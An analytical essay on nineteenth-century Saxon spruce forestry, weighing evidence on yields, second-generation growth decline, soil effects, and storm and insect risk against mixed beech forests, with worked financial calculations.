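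The foresters have a better case on growth, though the initial state of the forests matters. Woods that people have overcut, grazed and stripped of litter will usually grow faster for a while once this stops, whichever species are in them. Filling bare patches also raises yields, whether with beech or spruce. Scientific forestry included filling these gaps, controlling felling and buying out villagers' rights to pasture and litter, so the administration can fairly claim credit for the resulting growth, but that growth is not evidence for planting a single species.

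Another problem is that most of the mature timber Saxony sold in the nineteenth century must have come from trees that were already growing when Cotta started work there in 1811. A spruce planted that year and felled at 80 came down in 1891. At the pace of felling in the 1860s, many of the trees that supplied this timber probably dated from the middle of the eighteenth century. Some were planted spruce, but they had not grown up under his system.

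The young plantations supplied thinnings, and their growth allowed officials to fell the old trees faster without reducing the total stock. But most of the wood in the big harvests that made Saxony famous came from those old trees, not from the forest that the planners had designed. Much of the planned forest was still standing when Schlich's figures end.

### What would a mixed forest have earned?

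Dieterich's figures for four states allow a partial test of Saxony's choice of spruce. A full test would require a state like Saxony where equally careful foresters had kept the woods mixed, and no such state exists.

| State forests of | Net income 1850–59 (marks per hectare) | Net income 1895–1904 (marks per hectare) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 5.40 | 16.80 | 3.1-fold |
| Württemberg | 15.80 | 47.60 | 3.0-fold |
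| Saxony | 19.40 | 48.10 | 2.5-fold |
| Baden | 17.90 | 43.90 | 2.5-fold |

Saxony earned the most per hectare at both dates, but it did not pull away from the other states, and Württemberg had almost caught up by 1900. Prussia grew much of its timber on poor land, and Campbell Walker found Prussian yields ranging from 20 cubic feet an acre around Danzig to 56.5 around Erfurt. Prussian income still tripled, although part of the increase may reflect the provinces Prussia gained in the 1860s. The causes of rising forest income in these decades were at work in all four states.

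Baden's foresters let old timber accumulate. The stock in its high forest rose from 218 cubic metres per hectare in 1862 to 280 in 1902, and final fellings dropped from about 1.8 percent of the stock to 1.5. If these figures are right, Baden matched Saxony's growth in income while holding back wood it could have sold. But Dieterich did not trust the Baden inventories, because the method of estimating the stock had changed.

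The comparison would be stronger if Dieterich had broken down the incomes by tree species. He describes Saxony's woods as simpler than those in places with mostly mixed and uneven-aged forest, and the two south-western states probably had more forest of that kind. But foresters in the south-west also planted conifers, and they worked on different soils and sold in different markets. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a state needed forests as uniform as Saxony's to earn a similar income.

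Schlich's estimates for planting in Britain give a rougher comparison between species. He expects an acre of spruce felled at 90 years to yield 7,600 cubic feet, including thinnings, and an acre of beech felled at 120 years to yield 6,800. That is 84 cubic feet a year for spruce and 57 for beech, so a forester who wants the greatest volume would plant spruce.

The gap between spruce and beech closes when measured in revenue. In his estimates, mature beech sells for a shilling a cubic foot and mature spruce for eightpence. Either tree brings in about 54 shillings an acre a year before costs, averaged over the life of the crop. Discounting at 2.5 percent puts spruce ahead again by about a fifth, because the owner of the beech waits 30 years longer for the main harvest.

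The advantage of spruce was probably larger than that in Saxony, because English chairmakers paid well for beech, while German beech was sold largely as fuel and was losing buyers to coal. A well-run mixed forest in the Saxon hills would probably have produced less wood than the spruce and earned somewhat less money. But its income would probably also have grown severalfold, because it too would have started from overused land and benefited from the same railways and rising prices.

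All these comparisons depend on the land staying as productive as it was. Schlich himself insists that returns from a wood are "legitimate only if by their realisation the property is not reduced in value", and by value he means what the land can go on growing. He thought spruce could meet this condition even in pure stands, because it keeps a dense canopy into old age and its fallen needles cover the soil. Most second crops of spruce were still young, so he could not yet tell from the Saxon accounts whether he was right.

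## Did the second generation of spruce grow worse?

Second-generation spruce did grow worse on some land, and the decline worried the Saxon finance ministry enough that it commissioned a study. But the evidence does not show that German spruce forests in general lost 20 to 30 percent of their growth between generations. Several things besides the spruce could have slowed the trees, and few people have measured successive crops on the same ground.

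### Where the figure comes from

Scott took the figure from Richard Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), published by Oregon State University's forestry school. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann writes that many pure stands "grew excellently in the first generation" but declined in the second. He calls a drop of one or two site classes over "two or three generations of pure spruce" well known and frequently observed.

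Scott extends Plochmann's account, describing a "steep decline in growth rates" as though it followed generally once the first crop had used up the soil. Plochmann was writing about many stands, not all, and he allowed up to three generations for the full loss. The phrase "frequently observed" does not establish what share of the forest was affected, and the quoted passage names no district and gives no measurements. Scott also explains site classes as grades of timber, when they are grades of land.

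Plochmann's generations are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The first spruce planted under Cotta reached felling age only in 1891, and the second crop was still standing when Plochmann wrote. For a third crop to be 40 years old by 1968, foresters must have planted the first by about 1768 or felled trees early. Such stands existed, but they cannot have been typical of the forests that scientific forestry created.

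Later writers usually cite an older study for the decline. Wiedemann's *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen* (1925; first edition 1923) examined spruce in the middle and lower elevations of the Saxon state forests. The finance ministry, which owned the trees, commissioned the work, which suggests that its officials cared about more than the first crop.

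Wiedemann was studying spruce at the elevations where one would most expect trouble. Spruce grows naturally on the cold, wet heights of the Ore Mountains, along Saxony's southern border, but lower down it mostly replaced beech and other broadleaved trees. *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (Axer, Kluckow and Wagner, 2022) gives beech forest as the main natural vegetation even at its sites 545 and 749 metres up. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, places the decline in "lower Saxony", which sounds like the separate German state to the west. The word "lower" in Wiedemann's title may have misled him.

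That title names two problems. *Zuwachsrückgang* is a fall in increment, and *Wuchsstockung* is a stagnation, in which trees that should be growing quickly barely grow. Stagnation can be temporary. If a drought holds a stand back for ten years and the trees then recover, the site has not become permanently poorer, although a forester who measures the trees' height in the tenth year may put the land in a lower site class. *Zuwachsniveau, Zuwachstrend und episodische Zuwachseinbrüche* (Pretzsch, Ammer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the level of growth, its long-term trend and its temporary collapses in modern stands. Interpreting the Saxon evidence requires the same distinctions.

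Later writers disagree about what the Saxon trouble proved. Axer and colleagues cite Wiedemann on declines that followed soil degradation under repeated spruce crops. Evans reports that people blamed insects, polluted air, monoculture and intensive forestry in general, until it became clear that much of the spruce was growing on unsuitable land. Powers, a soil researcher at the US Forest Service, is the most dismissive, and *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests* (1999) lists Wiedemann's study among the sources of a "dogma" that conifers ruin the soil.

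Wiedemann could not have followed many complete second crops either. Spruce planted after an 1891 felling was at most 32 years old in 1923. A forester can learn a good deal from the height of a 32-year-old tree, but to judge the whole crop he has to assume that the stand will keep growing as it began.

### How spruce could spoil its own soil

The theory that spruce damages its own site begins with the needles. Before a tree sheds a needle, it takes back much of the nitrogen and phosphorus. Powers reports that in California ponderosa pine plantations, trees under a nearly closed canopy recovered about 60 percent of the nitrogen and 80 percent of the phosphorus. The fallen needles are poor food for soil animals, and microbes have trouble breaking down the compounds that remain. Spruce needles are also tough and acidic.

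Earthworms do badly on such litter. In a beech or mixed wood on decent soil, they drag fallen leaves down and mix them with the earth, producing a crumbly dark topsoil called *mull*. Under spruce, fungi and small insects break down most of the litter, slowly, and the needles pile up in a mat on top of the mineral soil. The extreme form of this mat is called *mor*, or raw humus, and *moder* is intermediate between mull and mor.

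As the mat thickens, it stores nitrogen that the trees have taken from the soil and cannot easily get back. This is what Plochmann meant when he wrote that the nutrient cycle nearly stopped. A soil can contain plenty of nitrogen while its trees have too little. Acids from the mat also wash down into the topsoil and carry away calcium and magnesium. The spruce roots stay near the surface, where the remaining nutrients are, so they dry out first in a drought. Shallow roots also anchor the trees less firmly in a storm.

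A second crop would inherit all of this and should suffer most when young, because young trees depend most on the soil. According to Powers, once the canopy has closed, the trees in a plantation get between half and two-thirds of the nitrogen, phosphorus and many other nutrients they need each year by moving them from old needles to new ones. Calcium is an exception and must keep coming from the soil. Saxony's stagnating stands would fit a shortage of this kind. But felling complicates the theory, because sun and warmth on a cleared site speed up the decay of the mat and release some of its nitrogen, some of which feeds the seedlings while the rest washes away.

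Good evidence for the first steps comes from the Ore Mountains. In the 1920s, some foresters there began planting circles of beech among the spruce, each 10 to 25 metres across, with five to seven per hectare. They hoped to preserve the soil and provide beech seed for the next forest. About a century later, Axer and colleagues dug at 41 points along a line running 50 metres east and west from the centre of each of four circles. The humus layer was thinnest and most active among the beeches, and it became thicker and less active with distance. The beeches' influence reached about 40 metres.

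That is convincing evidence that tree species alters the forest floor, because the beech and spruce stood on the same hillside under the same weather. But the damage was modest. Even 50 metres from the beeches, the statistical model predicted *mormoder*, the slowest-decaying humus type it covered, at only about one in ten points. The team also chose soils with medium nutrients and an average water supply, under intact stands. They measured humus rather than spruce growth, so the theory's last step, from a thicker mat to a smaller harvest, needs other evidence.

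Raw humus can also form without spruce. The Danish forester P. E. Müller, who gave the words mull and mor (raw humus) their scientific meaning in the 1870s and 1880s, found both under beech.

A different mechanism has better support on certain soils. Powers describes wet lowland sites with heavy clay, where water had drained through channels left by the roots of the old broadleaved forest. After the forest was gone, these channels slowly plugged. Water then stood in the soil in the wet season and kept the spruce roots near the surface, so in a dry summer they could not reach the moisture below. Powers relies on a German investigation from 1939 and a Danish one from 1961. He writes that on better-drained land the decline either did not occur or occurred only on ground that earlier use had already degraded.

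Powers treats this as a case of planting a tree in the wrong place, and therefore as an answer to the critics of monoculture. It does answer them on how widespread the decline was, but on the clay sites it supports part of Scott's argument. The first spruce crop grew well there because it used something the broadleaved trees had left behind, which was gone by the second crop. Scott thought this was stored fertility, but on these sites it was mainly drainage. Choosing land that suited the tree was also part of the foresters' job.

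### What else could have slowed the trees?

Villagers had raked leaves and needles off the forest floor for generations to use as animal bedding, which deprived the trees of the nutrients in that litter. Raw humus impoverishes soil in the opposite way, because the litter stays but piles up unused. Scott blames both a shortage of litter and a stalled nutrient cycle. Both could have occurred in the same forest, but hardly on the same square metre at the same time.

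Raking can also distort comparisons between two stands. A second crop of spruce may be shorter than a first crop of the same age in the next valley, but if villagers raked the first crop's site less, or if one of the sites had been a field, the difference may have nothing to do with the number of spruce crops. Powers reports that the American soil scientist Earl Stone, who reviewed the European research in 1975, considered many of the supposed declines more mythical than real. Stone attributed the declines that did occur to decades of litter gathering, a spell of farming between tree crops, and soil differences that predated the forest.

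Central Europe also had severe droughts in 1904, 1911 and 1921. Spruce suffers quickly in a dry summer because its roots are shallow, and it would have suffered most in the warmer, lower districts that Wiedemann studied. The droughts don't rule out soil damage, since a tree whose roots cannot get past the humus mat stops growing in a milder drought. But a few dry summers could make that damage look larger and more permanent than it was.

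Saxony was also one of the most industrial parts of Germany, and coal smoke can slow a spruce's growth, leaving a run of narrow rings, even when the tree looks healthy. *Calculation of the increment reduction in spruce stands by charcoal smoke* explains that sulphur compounds make the needles close their pores, which reduces the flow of water through the tree and slows its growth. The second crop was exposed to the smoke of 1910, which the first crop had not faced when it was young.

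Finally, the seed may have been unsuitable. In the nineteenth century many foresters bought spruce seed from dealers without knowing where it came from, and trees adapted to one climate can grow poorly in another. Unsuitable seed could make a second crop grow worse even on good soil. Powers ranks genetics well below soil and climate as an influence on what a site can produce, so seed probably explains only a small part of any decline.

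These causes would have left different patterns:

| If the cause was | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Damage by spruce to its own soil | Second crops shorter than nearby first crops planted in the same year on similar land |
| Plugged drainage channels | The same difference, but only on heavy, wet soils |
| Drought | Slow growth in first and second crops alike, with recovery afterwards |
| Litter raking | The worst growth on the ground that villagers raked most, whatever the number of spruce crops |
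| Smoke | The worst growth downwind of furnaces and towns, in stands of every age |
| Unsuitable seed | Poor growth that follows the origin of the seed, not the soil |

Only a comparison of first and second crops planted in the same year can isolate the effect of spruce on the soil. A forester who compares the second crop with old records of the first will also be measuring the effects of any changes in weather, air and seed.

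### Successive crops on the same land

According to Powers's account of Stone's review, the second crop generally grew better than the first where people kept detailed records. This is hard to reconcile with a general drop of 20 to 30 percent. Evans, who compared plantations around the world, found few demonstrable and widespread declines. He found reports of local declines in Denmark, the Netherlands and the Landes of south-western France, but none large enough to alarm him. He also reported that most second crops in Britain were at least as good as the first.

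A review for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, also concludes that later investigations in Germany did not confirm an extensive problem. However, it follows Evans's outline so closely that it adds little independent support. It also describes the hard evidence on successive crops as meagre, which weakens claims that growth held up as much as claims that it declined. Powers and Evans were both sympathetic to plantations, and Scott had reasons to see the decline as a fitting end to his parable.

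Foresters in south-western Sweden made one of the few direct tests with spruce. Their permanent plots lay within about 100 hectares of very uniform land that had been forested for centuries, which removes much of the uncertainty about past farming and soil differences. They compared first-generation growth, mainly from 1880 to 1919, with second-generation growth from 1950 to 1989. By age 40, the second-generation trees were about 20 percent taller and the stands had produced 40 percent more wood. The foresters thought nitrogen from polluted air was probably one of the main reasons, so the result does not show that growing two crops of spruce is good for the soil.

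In other plantations, the growth of the second generation depended heavily on the ground and what people did to it. Apart from the Swedish result, the figures below come from Evans.

| Place and tree | Change from crop to crop | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| South-western Sweden, spruce | Second crop 40% larger by age 40 | Nitrogen from the air, among other things |
| South Australia, radiata pine | Second crop about 30% smaller | Loss of organic matter during clearing, then weeds |
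| Swaziland, patula pine, most of the forest | Third crop about 6% larger than the second | None needed: no fertiliser, no improved seed |
| Swaziland, patula pine, one soil type | Second crop smaller than the first, third about equal to the second | Soil short of phosphate |
| Subtropical China, Chinese fir | Second crop about 10% smaller, third up to a further 40% smaller | Removal of whole trees and litter, then grass and bamboo |

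The Australian decline was large and well recorded. Powers notes that most of the areas mapped in the original survey fell by a yield class or more, so a single-species plantation can collapse in its second generation. But Australian foresters eliminated the decline while still growing pine, by leaving more organic matter on the ground and controlling the weeds. In Swaziland, where managers clear-felled about 62,000 hectares of pine every 15 to 17 years, most of the land showed no loss after three crops. Growing one species repeatedly therefore does not always cause a decline. But these were short-lived crops of pine in warm climates, and an 80-year crop of spruce has much longer to acidify a cold soil.

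These findings make Plochmann's figure believable for particular sites, especially wet clays and land that people had already exhausted, but very little evidence supports it as an average for German spruce.

### A forecast that could not fall

Foresters who used yield tables did not allow for a site getting better or worse. They graded a piece of land by the crop standing on it and used the same site class for the next crop. If the first crop on a hectare grew as in the better column of the invented table, they forecast 640 cubic metres in 80 years and another 640 in 160 years.

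Foresters built this assumption into the tables by the way they made them. Because they couldn't wait 80 years to watch a single stand grow, they measured stands of many ages at about the same time and joined the results into one curve, as though the 20-year-old stands would grow the way the 80-year-old ones had. This works only if both grow under the same conditions. If young trees are growing better than the old ones did at the same age, the forester will put young stands in a higher class than the land's history warrants. If the soil is failing, he will put them in a lower one.

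Growing conditions kept changing. *Growth dynamics in a changing environment* lists grazing, litter raking, felling methods, choice of species, fertiliser and air pollution among the ways people have altered how forests grow. Several of these changed during a single Saxon rotation.

The assumption was defensible, because a forecast needs a starting assumption and foresters could correct this one by measuring the young trees again halfway through the rotation. But by then, any trees they might have preferred to plant would have needed another 80 years to grow, and the increased harvests from the first crop had already been sold.

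He would also have had warnings. Karl Gayer, the advocate of mixed forests whom Scott mentions in a note, taught forestry in Munich and argued in *Der gemischte Wald* ("The Mixed Forest", 1886) that pure conifer stands and large clear-fellings endangered the soil's productive power. Müller's work on humus appeared in German the following year and gave foresters a way to describe what was happening on the forest floor. In the 1870s, the Bavarian chemist Ernst Ebermayer had already measured the nutrients that left the forest in raked litter.

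These warnings described a mechanism, but no one could yet show that the second crop had failed. In 1886, most of the spruce planted under the new system was still the first crop. Saxony's accounts were excellent, and the forest was growing faster than it had in 1850. Waiting for proof was slow but not absurd, though it was harder to defend by the time Wiedemann reported to the ministry nearly 40 years later. Some Saxon foresters did respond, as the beech circles show, but soil was only one of their reasons. The men who proposed the circles also wanted stands that storms and insects would damage less.

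### Faster growth since about 1960

German spruce has since grown faster than the old forecasts. In *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, Hans Pretzsch, Peter Biber and colleagues (2014) used experimental plots that foresters have measured since the nineteenth century to compare recent growth with that of stands of the same age in 1960. Individual spruces were growing about 32 percent faster and spruce stands about 10 percent. For beech, the figures were 77 and 30 percent.

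Growth has increased less for whole stands than for individual trees because faster-growing trees crowd each other out sooner. Modern stands contain 17 to 20 percent fewer trees than stands of the same age once did. The forest passes through its usual stages more quickly, which could let the owner fell earlier. Pretzsch and his colleagues attributed most of the acceleration to higher temperatures and longer growing seasons.

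In 2018 many of the same researchers reported, in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests since 1870*, that the wood of spruce, pine, beech and oak had become roughly 8 to 12 percent less dense since about 1900. If a spruce stand produces 10 percent more volume and each cubic metre is 10 percent lighter, its output by weight is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 of what it was. This is only an illustration, because the two changes cover different periods, but it shows that the volume of wood can rise without its total weight rising.

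The extra volume would have counted in full for the nineteenth-century treasury, which sold wood by the cubic metre. Lighter wood is worth less to a builder who needs strong timber or a papermaker who needs fibre. Scott's claim was about "wood fiber", and volume slightly overstates how much fibre a modern forest produces.

It is tempting to treat the faster growth as a refutation of Plochmann. It cannot be one on its own, because the growth of a second crop depends on the soil it inherits and on the conditions it lives through:

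growth of second crop = growth of first crop × effect of soil change × effect of climate and air

Suppose two generations of spruce reduced what a site could grow by 20 percent, while warmth and nitrogen raised growth by 35 percent. The second crop would grow 8 percent faster than the first (0.80 × 1.35 = 1.08). A forester would see an improvement, even though damage to the soil had kept growth from rising by the full 35 percent.

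Nitrogen pollution makes the comparison especially difficult. Engines, power stations and farms put nitrogen into the air, and rain carries it into the forest. This has been easing the nitrogen shortage that the theory of raw humus predicts for a second crop of spruce. Over time the pollution may worsen other shortages, because it makes the soil more acid and helps wash out calcium and magnesium. Evans mentions that German foresters were applying magnesium limestone to make up the loss.

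Drought and smoke can make soil damage look worse than it is, just as warmth and pollution can hide it. The growth records show only the combined effect of soil and these other conditions, so neither the stagnation before 1923 that Wiedemann investigated nor the fast growth of the 1990s is proof of the soil's condition.

(Scott's term for the worst cases, *Waldsterben*, belongs to the air-pollution debate of the 1980s. Bosch, Pfannkuch and colleagues, in *Über die Erkrankung der Fichte (Picea abies Karst.) in den Hochlagen*, describe what seemed to be a new disease in the Bavarian mountains from about 1980. It struck spruce of all ages, which is not how a second-generation decline would look.)

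Modern figures show that spruce forests have not stopped producing wood. The Bundeswaldinventur's *timber increment at a high level*, from Germany's third national forest inventory, reports an increment of 15.3 cubic metres per hectare a year for spruce and 10.3 for beech. Many of those spruce stands must be second crops or later. The comparison slightly overstates spruce's advantage, since growth depends on age and site and the two species do not occupy the same land. It also doesn't account for losses when beetles or storms kill trees before anyone can sell them at full price. The inventory also found that the acceleration in growth of the 1990s had not continued.

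Spruce's lead over beech almost disappears when measured by weight, because dry beech is roughly half again as heavy as the same volume of spruce. But the foresters were selling building timber by the cubic metre, and by volume spruce was still far ahead.

### A smaller second crop against a mixed forest

Even if Plochmann was right about a particular forest and its second spruce crop was a quarter smaller than the first, whether the owner would have done better with a mixed forest depends on what the mixed forest would have yielded. Suppose the first spruce crop yields 100 and every later one 75, while a well-run mixed forest yields 80 each time, and every crop takes 80 years.

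| Crop | Spruce | Spruce, running total | Mixed forest | Mixed forest, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 75 | 250 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 75 | 325 | 80 | 320 |
| 5 | 75 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| 6 | 75 | 475 | 80 | 480 |

From the second crop onwards, the spruce produces less than the mixed forest. But its first crop gives it a lead of 20, and each later crop reduces that lead by only 5, so the totals are not equal until the fifth crop, which would be harvested in 2211 if the forester planted the first spruce in 1811.

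The spruce yield falls short of Hartig's rule and the promised constant volume long before then, at the second felling. Yet over the first four crops, the spruce owner has still taken more wood in total than his neighbour with the mixed forest. Until the twenty-third century, the claims that the spruce forest failed and that it produced more wood can therefore both be true.

The meeting point is very sensitive to the mixed forest's yield:

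number of crops until the totals meet = 25 ÷ (mixed yield − 75)

If the mixed forest yields 85 per crop, its total yield overtakes that of the spruce by the third crop. At 77, this takes thirteen crops. At 75 or less, the mixed forest never catches up, because even the diminished spruce produces at least as much per crop.

It also matters whether the decline stops. If each spruce crop is a quarter smaller than the last, the first three yield 100, 75 and 56, for a total of 231. The mixed forest has produced 240 by then, and its lead will keep growing. On the poor soils in Swaziland, yields dropped once and then fell no further, while the Chinese fir came closer to a continuing decline. Too few third crops of German spruce have been measured to tell which pattern they follow.

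Eighty may be too high a figure for the mixed forest. German foresters set up long-term plots partly in the hope that mixtures would yield more wood, but early results showed pure spruce outgrowing every mixture on many sites. Wiedemann, whose name is associated with the decline of pure spruce, was among those who reported this. The trials mostly compared single generations, so they could not show what would happen to the soil over several. A mixture might still be safer even where it grows less.

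The comparison is less close for pure beech, which yields 68 percent as much wood per year as spruce in Schlich's estimates for Britain and 67 percent in the modern German inventory. A second crop of spruce that had lost a quarter of its growth would yield 75 percent as much as the first. A forester who replaced beech with spruce could therefore break his promise of a constant volume and still grow more wood for every later generation than beech would have.

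## Did storms and insects cancel the financial gains?

Even if spruce outgrew beech for generations, its owner could earn less than expected if the trees died before he could sell them at full price. Storms and insects cost German spruce growers a great deal, but economists who have compared the two species find that the damage narrows spruce's financial lead over beech without eliminating it. Their figures are averages, though, and the foresters had promised a steady volume of wood every year. A big storm disrupts that yearly supply far more than it lowers the average return.

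### Why even-aged spruce is so exposed

Spruce keeps its needles in winter, when Central Europe has many of its worst storms, so its crown catches wind that would pass through a leafless beech. Its roots are shallow, especially on wet ground. In a stand of equal height, the trees shelter one another, so those in the middle never grow the stout trunks and wide roots of trees at the forest's edge. Once the wind tears a gap in the stand, or a forester clear-fells a neighboring one, these sheltered trees are exposed to the next storm.

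The spruce bark beetle breeds almost only under the bark of spruce. A healthy spruce can drown a few attackers in resin, so in ordinary years the beetles live in fallen and sickly trees. A storm gives them thousands of fallen trees at once. Within a summer or two they may be numerous enough to overwhelm healthy spruces, and in a pure stand every neighbouring tree is another host.

The nun moth is less choosy. Its caterpillars eat the needles of pine as well as spruce, and in the worst outbreaks they strip broadleaved trees too, but they are most dangerous to spruce. Lemme (2012), in *Von Eulen, Spannern und Nonnen in Bayern*, a history of insect plagues in Bavaria's conifer forests, explains that spruce tolerates needle loss less well than pine and can die of sun damage even with about a fifth of its needles left.

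Outbreaks of the moth in Bavarian pine forests became more frequent towards the end of the nineteenth century. Lemme suggests that good management was one cause, because overcutting had ended and foresters had built up dense stands of pine, where the moth does well.

Insect plagues are much older than scientific forestry, however. In August 1890, during the moth outbreak in Upper Bavaria, the Munich newspaper Münchener Neueste Nachrichten printed a *Chronicle of the Destruction of Forests through the 'Nonne'*, which lists outbreaks going back to 1449. It puts the loss from a 1794 to 1797 outbreak in the Vogtland, where Saxony, Thuringia and Bavaria meet, at two million cords of wood. (A cord was a stack of roughly three cubic metres, though it varied from state to state.) That figure is suspiciously large for a few small principalities, and the newspaper was defending forest officials against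 people who blamed them for the plague. Still, trees that were mature in the 1790s had started growing long before Hartig or Cotta drew up a plan. Conifer woods were already risky to own, and scientific forestry extended them over land where beech used to grow.

### What a calamity does to a harvest plan

If a storm blew down every stand older than 40 years in the 80-hectare forest from the earlier examples, about 19,000 cubic metres of timber would fall, or nearly thirty years' harvest. This estimate is interpolated from the rows of the invented yield table.

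The owner cannot spread the sale over thirty years, because beetles and fungi get into the trunks and the wood soon loses its value. He has to sell within a year or two, when his neighbours are selling their own fallen timber. If he gets half the usual price, the storm brings in about fifteen years' income. Half is realistic, since Knoke, Stimm and colleagues (2005), in *Mixed Forests reconsidered*, use an earlier estimate that the owner of a destroyed stand receives 50 percent of his planned net revenue.

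His oldest surviving stand is now 40, so he will have no 80-year-old timber to sell for 40 years. If he lends out the fifteen years' income at 2 percent, he can draw a little over half his usual income each year until then, before deducting the cost of replanting 40 hectares at once. He could fell some stands early, but a hectare of 40-year-old trees holds only 280 cubic metres of timber.

Under Carl Heyer's rule, the owner should fell nothing at first, because the surviving stands add only about 280 cubic metres a year, less than the 475 a year needed to make up the shortfall in growing stock over forty years. The storm also disrupts the next rotation, because the 40 replanted hectares will all reach felling age in the same year. Unless the owner's successors fell some of them early and others late, they will have a single large block of tall spruce, as exposed as the one that blew down.

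### Ebersberg in 1890

Something similar happened in the Ebersberg forest, east of Munich, where foresters had planted large areas of pure spruce. In 1890 the nun moth stripped 2,800 hectares there, nearly half the forest, and another 2,000 hectares in other forests of the region. Lemme quotes a visitor named Pauly, who walked for an hour and a half past bare, brown trees and saw whitish moths on every trunk as far up as he could see.

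Pauly put the trees at more than 30 metres tall, so many were probably close to felling age. If the stripped stands held 400 cubic metres per hectare, a cautious guess for trees of that height, they contained 1.1 million cubic metres, about as much as Saxony felled in all its state forests in a year in the 1890s. Foresters laid some 70 kilometres of railway track and needed two years to get the wood out. Since the trees were nearly ripe, the state lost fairly little growth, but it could no longer choose when to sell. In 1894 a storm damaged the same forest.

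Worse damage followed in the pine woods of northern Bavaria in the mid-1890s, when caterpillars of another moth, the pine looper, fed on 50,000 to 100,000 hectares. In the forest outside Nuremberg alone, foresters clear-felled 6,300 hectares in two years.

How much money an owner lost depended heavily on whether he could find buyers. Münchener Neueste Nachrichten reported that in the 1740s, years after a caterpillar plague, 2,985 cords of dead wood still lay in a small part of the duchy of Meiningen until new glass furnaces used it up. Around 1900, after caterpillars had attacked the forests near Tichau in Upper Silesia, a prince's forester laid a narrow-gauge line to the main railway and found buyers early. The prince's own sawmills took most of the saw timber, a nearby cellulose factory took 10,000 cubic metres, and a timber merchant took all the pit props. This kept wood worth more than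 a million marks from quickly losing its value. A nun moth outbreak in Saxony in the early twentieth century cost the town of Zittau over 200,000 marks.

The Saxon state accounts are a better test of profits over a century than a list of disasters, because they record money actually received and spent, including cheap sales of storm wood. They show income rising in ten-year averages, which conceal bad years, and a calamity can even raise income in the year when the wood is sold. But a forest that kept losing its trees early could hardly have built up its growing stock, as Saxony's did. Storms and insects therefore did not cancel the gains there in the nineteenth century. The accounts don't show whether the same was true of the planned spruce forest, since most of the mature timber they cover came from trees that predated it.

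### Pricing the risk

To see how much the risk of disaster lowers the value of forest land, suppose planting a hectare costs 2,000, the harvest brings in 30,000 after 80 years, interest compounds continuously at 2 percent, and the cycle repeats forever. This is the soil rent calculation, expressed as the value of the bare land.

At 2% interest, compounded continuously, a sum due in *t* years is now worth e^(−0.02*t*) of its face value. For a sum due in 80 years, this is e^(−1.6), or 0.202.

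value of one crop = 30,000 × 0.202 − 2,000 = 4,057

value of the land = 4,057 ÷ (1 − 0.202) = about 5,080

The division adds up all the later crops, each of which is worth 0.202 times the one before.

Now add a 0.5 percent chance each year that a storm or insects destroy the stand, leaving nothing to sell, after which the owner replants at once. The chance that a stand survives for 80 years is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, so the expected present value of the harvest falls:

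30,000 × 0.202 × 0.67 = 4,060

The next crop may also start early, after a disaster, so the owner discounts it by the average discount factor over all possible starting dates. Stands that reach age 80 contribute 0.202 × 0.67, or 0.135, to that average. Those that die earlier contribute (0.005 ÷ 0.025) × (1 − 0.135), or 0.173, which brings the average to 0.308.

value of the land = (4,060 − 2,000) ÷ (1 − 0.308) = about 2,980

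An annual risk of one in two hundred has reduced the value of the land by 41 percent. The effect is large because the owner pays for planting immediately, while the income comes much later and is now uncertain.

Salvage sales offset part of the loss. Suppose a stand is worth nothing until age 40, then gains value steadily until it reaches 30,000 at age 80, and sells for half its value if it is destroyed. The land is then worth about 3,400. The owner recovers only about a fifth of the loss, because many stands are destroyed before they have any timber worth selling.

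The table repeats the calculation, without salvage, for other levels of danger. Knoke and colleagues assume that 75 percent of spruce stands reach the age of 100 under normal conditions and 53 percent where the danger is high. If the risk is the same every year, these survival rates correspond to yearly risks of about 0.29 and 0.63 percent.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Share of stands that reach 100 years | Value of the bare land |
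|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5,080 |
| 0.29% | 75% | 3,830 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 2,980 |
| 0.63% | 53% | 2,470 |

With these costs and prices, planting stops being profitable only when the yearly risk of losing a stand reaches about 1.4 percent. At that level, two in three stands die before age 80.

A constant risk affects the harvest much as a higher interest rate does. In the example, the owner has to discount his harvest at 2.5 percent instead of 2, which is a reason to fell sooner. With real spruce, he has another reason, because the risk rises as the trees grow older and taller.

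### Spruce, beech and mixtures

Dieter (2001), in *Land expectation values for spruce and beech calculated with Monte Carlo modelling*, used growth and survival records from one region of southern Germany to test whether risk should change what a profit-seeking owner plants and when he fells it. Dieter found that the owner should still plant spruce, even though it survives noticeably less often than beech, especially in old age, but should fell it at 80 years instead of 90.

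Knoke and colleagues also studied mixtures. They first ignored risk and found that, at 2 percent interest, a single 100-year crop of spruce was worth 5,800 euros per hectare and one of beech 2,750. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which timber prices varied and hazards sometimes destroyed a stand. Average net revenue from the final felling dropped from 33,200 to 24,500 euros for spruce, but only from 27,400 to 24,400 for beech, so risk removed almost all of spruce's advantage at harvest. Over the whole crop, spruce was still worth 1.7 times as much as beech, down from 2.1 times without risk, partly because it cost 1,000 euros a hectare less to plant.

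The results for mixtures are below, with pure spruce set at 100. Risk here is the standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies between simulated futures.

| Forest | Average return | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All spruce | 100 | 100 |
| 75% spruce, 25% beech | 90 | 77 |
| 50% spruce, 50% beech | 80 | 60 |
| All beech | 59 | 68 |

Half spruce and half beech is less risky than pure beech, although beech is the safer tree. The reason is that the two crops in the simulation usually had their bad luck at different times. When returns are unrelated, the risks combine like this:

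risk of the mixture = √[(spruce share × spruce risk)² + (beech share × beech risk)²]

This gives a risk of √(50² + 34²), or about 60, for the half-and-half forest. If the two halves always did well or badly together, the risk would be the plain average, 84.

The best share of beech then depends on how much the owner dislikes uncertainty. In these simulations, a moderately cautious owner did best with 10 percent beech and a very cautious one with 30 percent. When the team lowered spruce's chance of reaching 100 years to 53 percent and used a longer rotation for beech, the best shares rose to 30 and 50 percent, so even a very cautious owner in a high-risk region would keep half the land in spruce.

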